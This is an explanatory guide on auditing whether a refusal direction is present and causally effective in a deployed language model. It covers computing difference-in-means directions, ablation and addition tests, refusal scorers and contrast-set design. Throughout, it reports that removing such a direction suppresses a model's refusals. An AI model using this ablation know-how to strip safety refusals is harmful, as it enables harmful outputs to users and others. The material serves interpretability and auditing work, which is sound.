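# How to verify that a refusal direction is present and causally effective in a deployed language model

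## What the check claims and what it needs

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers propose as a cause of these refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported one such direction in each of 13 open chat models. An auditor wants to know whether one particular deployed model has a refusal direction and whether its refusals depend on it.

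### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (18 to 80 in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing the vector.

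The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is its value at one layer and one position. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) describes the residual stream entering layer $l$ (numbering from zero) as the sum of $2l+1$ contributions, one from the token's initial embedding and two from each earlier layer. An activation at the start of layer 12 is therefore the sum of 25 contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and it generates the reply one token at a time.

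Before a chat model receives a request, software places the request in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the model's turn starts. The markers between the request and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. In Llama 3 they are an end-of-turn marker, a header that names the assistant and a line break; in Llama 2 they are little more than a closing instruction tag. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention carries information about the request into them. At the last of these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. The post-instruction tokens are therefore a natural place to look for a decision about refusing, and Arditi and colleagues drew all their candidate directions from them.

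### What a direction is and how to compute one

An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry in its vector, so a large model's activation space has thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a unit vector $\hat{r}$, meaning a vector of length one. The projection of an activation $x$ onto it, $\hat{r}\cdot x$, is the amount of the activation that lies along that direction, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). Setting the component along that direction to zero leaves (0, 4), with the part at right angles unchanged. Removing a refusal direction is the same operation in more dimensions, and this check does it only during the measurement.

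To find the direction, the auditor needs a contrast set: a group of prompts $R$ that the model refuses and a group $A$ that it answers. The difference in means is the average activation on the first group minus the average on the second:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads prompt $t$. Averaging removes much of the variation within each group but keeps every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones, so a careless contrast set can yield a direction for topic or phrasing. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions as their two groups.

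Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 80 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 400 candidates. The length of $r_i^{(l)}$ is the distance between the two group averages, and dividing $r_i^{(l)}$ by its length gives the unit vector. Researchers still use this simple method. For example, *Component and Dimension Sparsity*, from October 2026, starts from the same formula.

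### The 2024 finding and its limits

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues selected a single direction by testing candidates on a small validation set. Removing it from the residual stream while the model replied to 100 harmful instructions reduced refusals. Adding it during replies to 100 harmless instructions made the models refuse those too, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers took the ease of these interventions as evidence that current safety training is brittle.

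The two tests follow from a hypothesis about how refusal works. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an earlier online account of the same project, describes a first attempt to trace refusal to particular attention heads and neurons, which produced only a rough outline of a circuit. The researchers then supposed that many different harmful requests lead to one intermediate feature, which triggers refusal. If so, erasing that feature should block refusal and injecting it should cause refusal.

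Arditi and colleagues called their result closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to extract the direction, and said their extraction relied on several heuristics. They warned that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones. They also left open what the direction means. They named it for the effect of intervening on it, and the underlying concept could be "harm", "danger", or something that has no name.

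Later work gives some support to that last caution. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added a difference-in-means direction to Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on prompts that it was already refusing. The model still refused, but it talked more about harm and less about being a language model. Harm vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 hits per 100 tokens, while a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.16. So a direction of this type can affect the wording of a refusal as well as whether the model refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction. An auditor can accept both findings and still use the check to test whether one direction has a causal effect on refusals. Claiming that it is the only such direction, or that it represents the idea of refusing, requires other evidence.

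### Four claims in one

The claim that the refusal direction is present and causally effective in a deployed model consists of four separate claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true. The first is that the direction separates the prompts the model refuses from those it answers. The second is that removing the direction lowers the refusal rate. The third is that adding it raises the refusal rate on prompts the model would otherwise answer. The fourth is that the model on the auditor's machine is the same as the deployed one.

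Separation is the easiest claim to show and to overrate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) ran the same kind of test on the tendency of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to meet some awkward requests with a clarifying question. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, predicted from the model's state just before the reply whether it would ask one, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (chance is 0.5). But a probe on a Llama model with one billion parameters, which had never written those replies, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. A good part of the signal was therefore probably ambiguity in the requests, which any competent model represents. Intervention gave much better evidence. Removing the direction cut the clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 test prompts and from 23 to 5 on another, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23 of them.

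Removing the direction tests whether the model needs it to refuse, while adding it tests whether it is enough to make the model refuse. A direction could pass one test and fail the other. If either of two separate signals can trigger a refusal, adding one will produce refusals, but removing it may change very little because the other can still trigger one. If refusal requires both signals together, removing one will stop it, but adding one to a harmless prompt will not produce a refusal.

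A behaviour can also depend only partly on a direction. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained after the direction was removed, so the direction accounted for most of that behaviour and something else accounted for the rest.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited refusal in five instruction-tuned models. They issued one certificate (a statistical rule that asserts a claim with a stated maximum chance of error) for the claim that removing some direction stops most refusals, and another for the claim that adding some direction causes them. The direction can be different in each claim. Arditi and colleagues used the same vector for both tests. An auditor who refers to *the* refusal direction is claiming that a single direction has both effects, and so has to run both tests on one vector.

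### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Inferring a model's mechanism from its replies can fail completely, even with a great many prompts, though it would be far more convenient than recording the model's internals. Two tiny networks of noisy on-off units, built by He and colleagues, show why. In one, the units feed back into each other; in the other, the signal passes along a chain. At a fixed delay after the input, the two networks' outputs have exactly the same probabilities, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

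That is a proof about toy networks, and no one has shown two full-sized chat models with identical behaviour and different insides. The evidence from real language models is less rigorous but supports the same conclusion. He et al. tested three models of one family that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs two attention heads to do this, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion need three. The same difficulty applies to refusal. A model whose refusals all pass through one direction and a model with several redundant routes could both refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the auditor would see the difference only by removing the direction.

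### What access the check needs

The auditor must be able to read the model's activations at every layer and post-instruction token, and to change them while the model is generating a reply. An API, through which customers send and receive text, normally allows neither, so an outsider with only an API cannot run the check. Some APIs also return token probabilities, which can show how close a model came to refusing, but not which internal direction the refusal depended on.

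Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, order levels of access from the model's output, to the raw scores behind it, to the hidden layers one at a time. The refusal check needs more than any of these levels, because they only let an auditor read from the model and the check also requires intervening on it. They also found that an auditor can sometimes make up for poor access with more data or computing power, particularly in audits of fairness. That doesn't work here, because an auditor can't intervene on the model by running more read-only queries. Computing power is a small obstacle in any case, since selecting a direction took about an hour for the largest models Arditi and colleagues studied.

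Downloadable weights provide the access the check needs, although a hosting company may serve a copy that differs from the published one. For closed models, the developer decides whether to grant access, and Goyal and colleagues note that firms resist because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. Jalal-Kamali studied six frontier models but could not examine the internals of four because their weights were unavailable. When METR (2026), a leading outside evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it listed API access to the model and its raw reasoning among the things OpenAI had provided, but did not list activations.

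This has begun to change. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes its terms, which mention model checkpoints and source code. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyse model internals. The announcement promises "deep access", which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised as vague. For this check, the terms would have to include permission to alter activations, because reading activations would be enough only for the separation test.

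The weights don't have to leave the developer's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes secure environments where auditors can run their own tests without the developer being able to watch or influence them. By then, a trial of one such system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had covered only small, non-production models. The refusal check would suit such an environment because the auditor needs to take away only refusal counts and projections.

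With access in place, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose a refusal scorer, the rule or model that labels each response as a refusal or not.
2. Assemble the contrast set, and set aside held-out prompts that play no part in computing or selecting the direction.
3. Compute the candidate directions and select one layer and token position.
4. Fix the sample sizes and pass thresholds before looking at any held-out result.
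5. Test whether the direction separates refused from answered prompts.
6. Run the removal test, and repeat it with a control direction that is random or unrelated.
7. Run the addition test on harmless prompts, with the same kind of control.
8. Confirm that the tested model is the one in service.

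## Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Every behavioural result in the check is a count of the model's refusals with the direction left alone, removed or added. A person could label all of these responses by hand, but selecting a direction takes thousands more scores, so researchers leave most of the labelling to an automated refusal scorer. Scorers make more mistakes than one might expect. On one set of responses, a widely used type missed 44% of the refusals that human readers found.

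### Phrase matching

The simplest scorer checks a reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues had each model write a reply of up to 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token so that a repeat run would give the same text. They then searched the reply for 12 phrases: apologies such as "I'm sorry", self-descriptions such as "As an AI", and statements of inability such as "I cannot". They counted the reply as a refusal if it contained any of these phrases, ignoring capitalization, and as a non-refusal otherwise.

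This takes almost no compute, and anyone with the list can reproduce the count exactly. But the list only catches refusals worded the way its compilers expected. A model that replies "That would put people in danger, so let's talk about what led to this" has refused without using any of the 12 phrases. An English list also misses refusals in other languages, and a list typed with straight apostrophes can miss "I can't" typed with a curly one.

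The opposite error occurs when a helpful reply contains a listed phrase, as a letter of apology that the user asked for might. Because a match anywhere in the reply counts, this error is more likely in longer replies. A rule that uses only a short stretch of text, such as He and colleagues' 12-token rule, reduces that risk but can't detect a later shift between refusing and complying. The auditor has to use the same length for the normal and the altered model.

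### The log-odds of a refusal opening

Many models begin most of their refusals in the same way. An auditor can therefore estimate how close a model is to refusing before it has written anything, using the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply. For each model family, Arditi and colleagues listed the set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens most likely to open a refusal. They added up the probabilities $p_t$ of those tokens and converted the sum to log-odds:

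$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{score} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A score of zero means refusal openings have half the total probability. At 95% the score is 2.9, and at 5% it is −2.9. The conversion spreads out values near 0 and 1, where large differences are hard to see in the plain probabilities. For example, 99% and 99.9% look almost the same but score 4.6 and 6.9.

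Llama 3's set of refusal tokens contains only "I", because its refusals usually begin "I cannot". Qwen's contains "I" and "As", the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

Computing a log-odds score takes one pass through the model, while generating a full reply takes up to 512. Testing 400 candidate directions on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts requires 25,600 scores, which is practical at one pass each but very slow with full replies. Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds to compare candidates and to filter their prompts, dropping harmful ones that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above it. The baseline refusal rate on the remaining harmful prompts is therefore high partly because of the filtering.

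They considered the full reply a more accurate basis for judging refusal than the log-odds of its first token. Many helpful replies start with "I", the same token that begins "I cannot". In one of their examples, a Llama 3 model with its refusal direction removed opens with "I'm happy to help!" A refusal that starts with "Unfortunately" adds nothing to the log-odds score. A reasoning model usually starts with a chain of thought, so its first token reveals little about the answer. The log-odds are suitable for narrowing down candidates, but the final count should use full replies.

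### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on human-labelled examples. It takes the request and the response together and outputs a label, so it can recognise a refusal that contains no stock phrase. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses one called WildGuard to measure all its refusal rates.

Another option is the SORRY-Bench judge, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on human judgements of refusal. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* to score about 20,000 responses that 32 models gave to requests for toxin designs. The judge runs on a single GPU, so an auditor can use it inside a developer's secure environment without sending any text out.

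A trained classifier's weakness is that it depends on its training examples. If those came mostly from ordinary models, it may not do as well on a model whose activations are being altered.

### A general model given written criteria

An auditor can also give a capable general model a written definition of refusal, along with the request and the response, and ask it for a label. Quan and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without labelled examples, and it agreed with human labels more often than the SORRY-Bench judge did. They still chose the judge because 20,000 paid queries would have cost too much. An audit of one model needs far fewer final labels, so cost matters less. The stronger objection is confidentiality, since a secure environment may not allow auditors to send text to an outside company.

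In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used four models to judge whether responses gave meaningful help with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general chat model, agreed best with human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The models were judging harm, however, rather than refusal itself.

Written criteria let the auditor decide in advance how to label awkward cases, such as a clarifying question or a warning followed by a full answer. The audit record should include the exact wording of the criteria and the version of the scoring model, because changing either can change the labels.

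### Refusing is not the same as doing no harm

Arditi and colleagues scored every reply for refusal, using the 12 phrases, and for safety, using Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. They describe several ways the two scores can disagree. A model can answer a harmful request without refusing and still produce nothing harmful, because it corrects a false claim in the request or gives useless instructions. It can also open with a stock refusal and then supply the harmful material. Phrase matching counts that reply as a refusal.

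The check measures refusal. If removing a direction makes a model attempt every request, the direction controls refusal even when the attempts are too incompetent to be dangerous. How much harmful output a model produces depends on its ability as well as its willingness, so models with very different refusal rates can produce similar amounts. Quan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of their requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet almost the same share of each model's outputs (24.1% and 24.4%) passed the study's computational screens for a plausible toxin.

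A harm score can't replace a refusal score in the addition test, because the requests are harmless and both a helpful answer and a refusal are safe. The substitution is more defensible on harmful requests, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) makes it for a reasoning model, but it works only if the model says something harmful whenever it doesn't refuse. Different harm judges also score the same text differently. In Bosco and Srinivasan's study, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 counted 98% of one set of jailbroken responses as successful attacks, and ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, counted 78%.

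For reasoning models, the auditor must also decide whether to score the final answer or the chain of thought. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the model explores ways to carry out a harmful request in its chain of thought and then refuses in its final answer. This response is a refusal if the auditor scores the final answer, which is the part the user asked for. Harmful material in the chain of thought is worth recording separately.

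### How well scorers agree with people

Three of these studies compared scorers with human labels. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Three annotators labelled every response, and the main comparison uses the 401 they agreed on. Quan and colleagues sampled 200 responses across their 32 models. Their two annotators agreed on 90.5% and settled the rest by discussion, ending with 94 refusals and 106 non-refusals. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model they studied.

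| Study | Scorer | Overall agreement | Refusals labelled correctly | Non-refusals labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Phrase matching | 90.0% | not given | not given |
| | WildGuard | 96.3% | not given | not given |
| Quan and colleagues | Phrase matching | 77.5% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| | SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.4% | 98.1% |
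| Yang and colleagues | Phrase matching | 68% | 36% | 100% |
| | Llama Guard | 86% | 84% | 88% |

Phrase matching comes last in all three studies, but its figures range from 90% down to 36%. Part of that gap exists because the 90% is agreement over all responses, while the 36% is the share of refusals that phrase matching caught. Overall agreement in the three studies is 90%, 77.5% and 68%.

Overall agreement also depends on how many of the responses are refusals. In the biosecurity study, phrase matching correctly labeled nearly all non-refusals but only a little over half of refusals. With those error rates, it would agree with people on 60% of responses from a model that refuses nine requests in ten, and on 88% from a model that refuses two in ten. So if removing the direction reduces refusals, this scorer will look more accurate even though its error rates haven't changed. The auditor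 therefore needs both sensitivity, the share of true refusals that the scorer labels as refusals, and specificity, the share of non-refusals it labels as non-refusals.

Leaving out the difficult responses raises the XSTest figures. WildGuard's agreement is 96.3% without them, but 89.5% on all 450 responses when measured against the majority label. Phrase matching agreed with individual annotators 84.1% to 87.6% of the time.

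The accuracy of phrase matching also depends on how a model words its refusals. In the biosecurity study, most of the refusals it missed were indirect. A longer list doesn't seem to solve this, because Quan and colleagues used 31 phrases, against 12 in Arditi's list, and still missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Yang and colleagues likewise concluded that simple pattern matching could not cover all the ways their reasoning model refused.

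The 36% is also a rough estimate, because the percentages in that study imply only 25 refusals. Phrase matching caught 9 of them and Llama Guard caught 21. The 95% confidence interval for phrase matching is about 20% to 55%, so the true figure could be close to the 56.4% in the biosecurity study. Llama Guard's advantage is too large to attribute to the small sample.

These numbers may not hold for another model, but they are reason enough not to use phrase matching as the only scorer for a final result. They also suggest that a good classifier or general model can agree with human labels about as well as a second human does.

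### Partial refusals

Some responses have no clear label. The XSTest annotators disagreed on about 11% of responses. One response asked the user for more details before recommending a restaurant. Another said that, as an AI, the model couldn't give specific pest-control advice, and then offered general information. A third objected to the premise of an odd question. WildGuard labelled all three as refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats these as ambiguous responses rather than scorer errors, which is fair, but an auditor still has to decide how to count them.

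How partial refusals are counted can decide the result. Suppose a model normally refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests outright, and with the direction removed it refuses 20 outright and partially refuses 30. The refusal rate after removal is 20% if partial refusals count as compliance and 50% if they count as refusals. Both counts are defensible, but the first makes the effect look much stronger. The auditor should fix a rule before looking at any held-out responses, give partial refusals their own label, and report the result under both counts. If the model passes under only one of them, the report should say so.

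A reasonable rule is to ask whether the user received a substantial part of what they requested. Under that rule, a warning or an apology followed by a full answer is not a refusal. A clarifying question is harder to classify because the model may answer once it has the details. In a single-turn test, it is best to leave such questions in the partial group.

### Broken text can look like compliance

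An intervention on activations can damage a model so badly that it writes repetitive nonsense. Such text is neither a refusal nor an answer, so a scorer with only those two labels will mislabel it.

Bosco and Srinivasan found that a judge model had counted incoherent text as compliance. They were testing Falcon-Mamba, a model that uses a recurrent update in place of attention, with an existing defence that adds a refusal direction to the residual stream whenever a detector flags a harmful prompt. The defence should have increased refusals, but the judge, Llama Guard 3, scored 100% of the responses as successful attacks under each of three types of jailbreak. Only 9.5% of the 600 responses passed a coherence screen, and most of the rest were useless, repetitive text.

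This happened abruptly in a second experiment on the same model, in which the researchers pushed one component of each selected layer's output towards refusal with increasing strength. At strength 2, 98.6% of the text was coherent, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time, and the model refused 43.3% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. At strength 4, only 17.1% of the text was coherent, attack success was 100%, and refusals of harmless prompts had fallen to zero. Without the coherence figure, a stronger push towards refusal would seem to have abolished refusal.

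In both experiments the researchers amplified a direction. An auditor who made the same scoring error in the addition test could wrongly fail a direction that does cause refusals. The error is more dangerous in the removal test, because a damaged model would appear to have stopped refusing and the auditor would pass the direction. Phrase matching is especially prone to this error because nonsense rarely contains a listed phrase. When nonsense does contain one, as in a reply that repeats "I cannot" until it runs out of tokens, phrase matching counts it as a refusal.

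The remedy is a third label for incoherent text, which counts as neither refusal nor non-refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan's screen counts the distinct bigrams in a response, which are the different pairs of adjacent words or tokens. Text stuck in a loop has few. Fluent nonsense can pass such a screen, so someone should also read a sample of the responses.

The auditor should then report refusals, answers and incoherent responses as shares of all prompts. Suppose that after removing the direction, the auditor gets 10 refusals, 30 answers and 60 incoherent responses from 100 prompts. The refusal rate is 10% if the incoherent responses count as non-refusals and 25% if the auditor drops them. Neither rate is much use, because the intervention's main effect was to damage the model.

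This problem can be rare overall but severe in one condition. Two people checked a sample of responses from across Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments. Of the 67 responses that the judge had flagged as successful attacks, they both rated only 4 as incoherent.

### Correcting the count

If the auditor knows a scorer's sensitivity and specificity, simple arithmetic can correct its count. Let $p$ be the true refusal rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The scorer's refusals consist of the true ones it catches and the non-refusals it mislabels, so the measured rate $q$ is

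$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Take the phrase matching figures from Quan and colleagues, a sensitivity of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. Suppose the model really refuses 90% of harmful requests normally and 20% with the direction removed. The measured rates are

$$0.564 \times 0.90 + 0.038 \times 0.10 = 0.511$$

$$0.564 \times 0.20 + 0.038 \times 0.80 = 0.143$$

A true fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 20% therefore appears as a fall from about 51% to 14%. An auditor who saw only the measured figures would think that the model originally refused barely half of harmful requests, and that the direction accounted for 37 percentage points of refusal instead of 70.

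Solving the first equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the altered model this is $(0.1432 - 0.038)/0.526 = 0.20$, which recovers the true 20%. The same formula turns 51.1% back into 90%.

The scorer multiplies any true difference between two conditions by 0.526, the denominator. Better scorers shrink the difference less. With the error rates from the same 200 responses, the true fall from 90% to 20% would appear as follows.

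| Scorer | Measured, normal model | Measured, direction removed | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 51% | 14% | 37 points |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 85% | 28% | 56 points |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 19% | 61 points |

Dividing by 0.526 to correct the measured rate nearly doubles its random error, even before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. The correction can also produce impossible rates. For example, a measured rate of 2% becomes −3%, which may be due to chance or to the scorer mislabeling fewer non-refusals here than it did in validation. Using an accurate scorer is therefore better than correcting the results of a poor one.

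To test the effect of scorer error, Quan and colleagues randomly changed the judge's labels at its known error rates and recalculated their results 10,000 times. Their final measure of harmful output moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. An auditor can't assume that judge errors will affect a refusal rate as little, because Quan and colleagues later screened responses for biological plausibility, which removed many refusals that the judge had mistaken for compliance. A refusal test has no later screen to remove these errors.

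### Validating on the normal and the altered model

The correction assumes that the scorer's error rates are the same in every condition. One good reason, among others, to doubt this is that an intervention can change the wording of refusals, as Khindkar and Povarova's did. In one experiment in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a model responded to a vague request by asking for more context. After steering, it said explicitly that it couldn't give harmful suggestions. Phrase matching would record a change from answering to refusing, though the user got no suggestions either time.

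A change in wording alone can create a false pass. Suppose the true refusal rate is 90% both before and after removing the direction, but the altered model refuses less directly, so the sensitivity of phrase matching falls from 0.564 to 0.36. The measured rate then drops from 51% to 33%. Correcting both figures with the original sensitivity makes the error larger, giving an apparent fall from 90% to 55%.

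Bosco and Srinivasan found that a scorer's error can be much larger in one condition than in another. They removed either a refusal direction or a random control direction from RWKV-6, another recurrent model, and Llama Guard 3 scored 54.7% of the responses as successful attacks for the refusal direction and 32.3% for the control. Human raters who read a sample from each condition put the figures at 60.7% and 5.9%. The gap between the conditions was therefore 22 points by the judge's count and 55 by the human count. The control sample had only 17 responses, but the upper end of a 95% interval for the human figure is about 27%, still below the judge's 32.3%. The researchers had compared the judge with people response by response only on Falcon-Mamba, where the two agreed 94.8% of the time, so that comparison did not reveal the problem.

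The auditor must therefore validate the scorer on responses from the normal model, the altered model and the control runs. Bosco and Srinivasan's procedure is worth copying. Two raters worked independently and in different orders, and they saw only the request and the response, not the model, the condition or the judge's verdict.

A successful removal test leaves few refusals, so a random sample of the altered model's responses may contain too few to estimate the scorer's sensitivity. The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling separately from the responses the scorer marked as refusals and from the rest. Suppose the scorer marks 14 of 100 responses as refusals. Raters read all 14 and a random 43 of the other 86. They find that 13 of the 14 are real refusals and that the scorer missed 3 among the 43. Since the raters read half of the other 86, the estimate is 13 + 2 × 3 = 19 refusals in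 100. This estimate requires no assumptions about error rates on the normal model. With test sets of this size, it may be simplest for the raters to read every response.

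## Choosing the prompts that define the direction

The difference in means includes every average difference between the two groups of prompts, so the choice of prompts largely determines what the direction represents. In most published contrast sets, the refused prompts ask for help with crimes and the answered ones ask for help with ordinary chores. The groups therefore differ in topic, wording and harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses.

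A simplified model makes this precise. Suppose each activation is a sum of features, where $f_k$ is the direction for one property, such as the topic or the decision to refuse, and $a_k(t)$ is the amount of that property in prompt $t$. The difference in means is then

$$r = \sum_k \left(\bar{a}_k^{R} - \bar{a}_k^{A}\right) f_k$$

where $\bar{a}_k^{R}$ and $\bar{a}_k^{A}$ are the averages over the refused and answered groups. A property with the same average in both groups drops out. Every other property stays in, in proportion to the gap.

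If the groups differ by 2 units of refusal and 3 units of topic, and the two features are at right angles, the difference in means is (2, 3). Its cosine similarity with the refusal feature is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Removing this mixed direction from an activation with 2 units of refusal and no topic would leave 69% of the refusal in place, so the removal test could fail on a model that does have a refusal direction. The separation test could also pass on a model that never refuses, because a direction that is mostly topic will still separate prompts about burglary from prompts about baking.

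### The standard design

Arditi and colleagues sampled their 128 harmful instructions from three public collections, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023. They used another 32 from HarmBench to choose among the candidate directions. They took the same numbers of harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training models to follow instructions, where a typical example asks for a Memorial Day speech. The instructions for the final tests came from JailbreakBench and Alpaca, and no instruction appeared in more than one set.

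Keeping the sets separate matters because the best of several hundred candidates will score well partly by luck, and only held-out prompts show how much. Taking the harmful selection prompts from a different collection is a further safeguard, since a direction fitted to AdvBench's phrasing would probably do worse on HarmBench. The harmless prompts lack this safeguard because they all come from Alpaca. A rule against repeated instructions doesn't exclude paraphrases, so an auditor should also search for near-duplicates.

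A model sometimes answers a prompt labeled harmful or refuses one labeled harmless. Arditi and colleagues dropped such prompts using the log-odds of a refusal opening, but they describe this filter only for the selection and test prompts. It makes sense to filter the prompts that define the direction too, and there are few enough of them to score each on the model's full reply.

An auditor can probably compute the direction with fewer than 128 prompts per group. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions computed from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts with one computed from a pool of about 20,000. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.90 in 100 random draws. But a direction computed the same way from XSTest prompts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with directions from that pool. Drawing more prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce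 a difference in topic or style between the groups.

Even a stable direction can give unstable test results. In the same study, the researchers made five random draws of 33 refused prompts, three from each of 11 categories, and removed each resulting direction from Qwen-7B-Chat. This stopped between 17% and 64% of refusals, depending on the draw. An auditor who tried five draws and reported only the best would overstate the effect. Setting the number of draws in the plan and reporting every result avoids this.

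### Four pools instead of two

The standard design treats "harmful" and "refused" as the same label. Crossing the two gives four pools. These are the counts in a labelled set that *There Is More to Refusal* built from XSTest:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 161 | 32 |
| Harmless prompt | 32 | 194 |

The usual contrast subtracts the answered harmless prompts from the refused harmful ones, so harm and refusal change together. Comparing refused and answered prompts within a row keeps the harm label fixed and varies only the behaviour. That is closer to what the auditor wants to know, but one of the two pools in each row is small, because a well-trained model rarely answers harmful prompts or refuses harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned to SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of request,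 to find enough harmful prompts that their models answered, because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench.

The within-row directions differ considerably from the standard one. In *There Is More to Refusal*, the direction between refused and answered harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.47 with the standard direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT. For refused and answered harmless prompts, the cosine was about 0.10. Noise explains little of this difference, since directions computed from separate samples of the harmless pools had a cosine of 0.77 with each other. The researchers concluded that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts rather than a general axis of refusal.

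Among harmless prompts, though, the refused ones may have unusual features. XSTest's harmless prompts use words such as "kill" and "strangle" in innocent senses. A contrast built from them picks up that vocabulary along with the refusal, so neither row measures refusal alone.

### Harmfulness or refusal

A model might first classify a request as harmful and then, in a separate step, trigger a refusal. A direction computed from the standard contrast set could correspond to either step. Arditi and colleagues did not determine which, and Zhao and colleagues tested the question on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

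The researchers first examined harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by harm, so the answered harmful prompts were closer to refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless prompts were closer to answered harmless ones. At the last post-instruction token, activations grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, mostly from the same prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. The concept a direction tracks therefore depends on the token position as well as the contrast set.

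The addition test can't separate the two either. On harmless prompts in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer did so every time. (In the other two models the harmfulness direction was much weaker.)

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a harmless instruction, such as one about killing the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", as if the instruction were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal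 direction did not.

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence of what the refusal direction represents, because "No" is both a natural start to a refusal and the correct answer to the question. A direction that only made negative replies more likely would give much the same result.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the cosine of 0.10 in Gemma. If over-refused prompts sit close to refused harmful ones at the end of the template, the difference between refused and answered harmless prompts should align substantially with the standard direction. The studies used different models and slightly different token positions, so both results may be right. An auditor can check the deployed model by projecting a few dozen over-refused prompts onto the chosen direction. The direction tracks refusal if their projections resemble those of refused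 harmful prompts, and harmfulness if they resemble those of answered harmless prompts.

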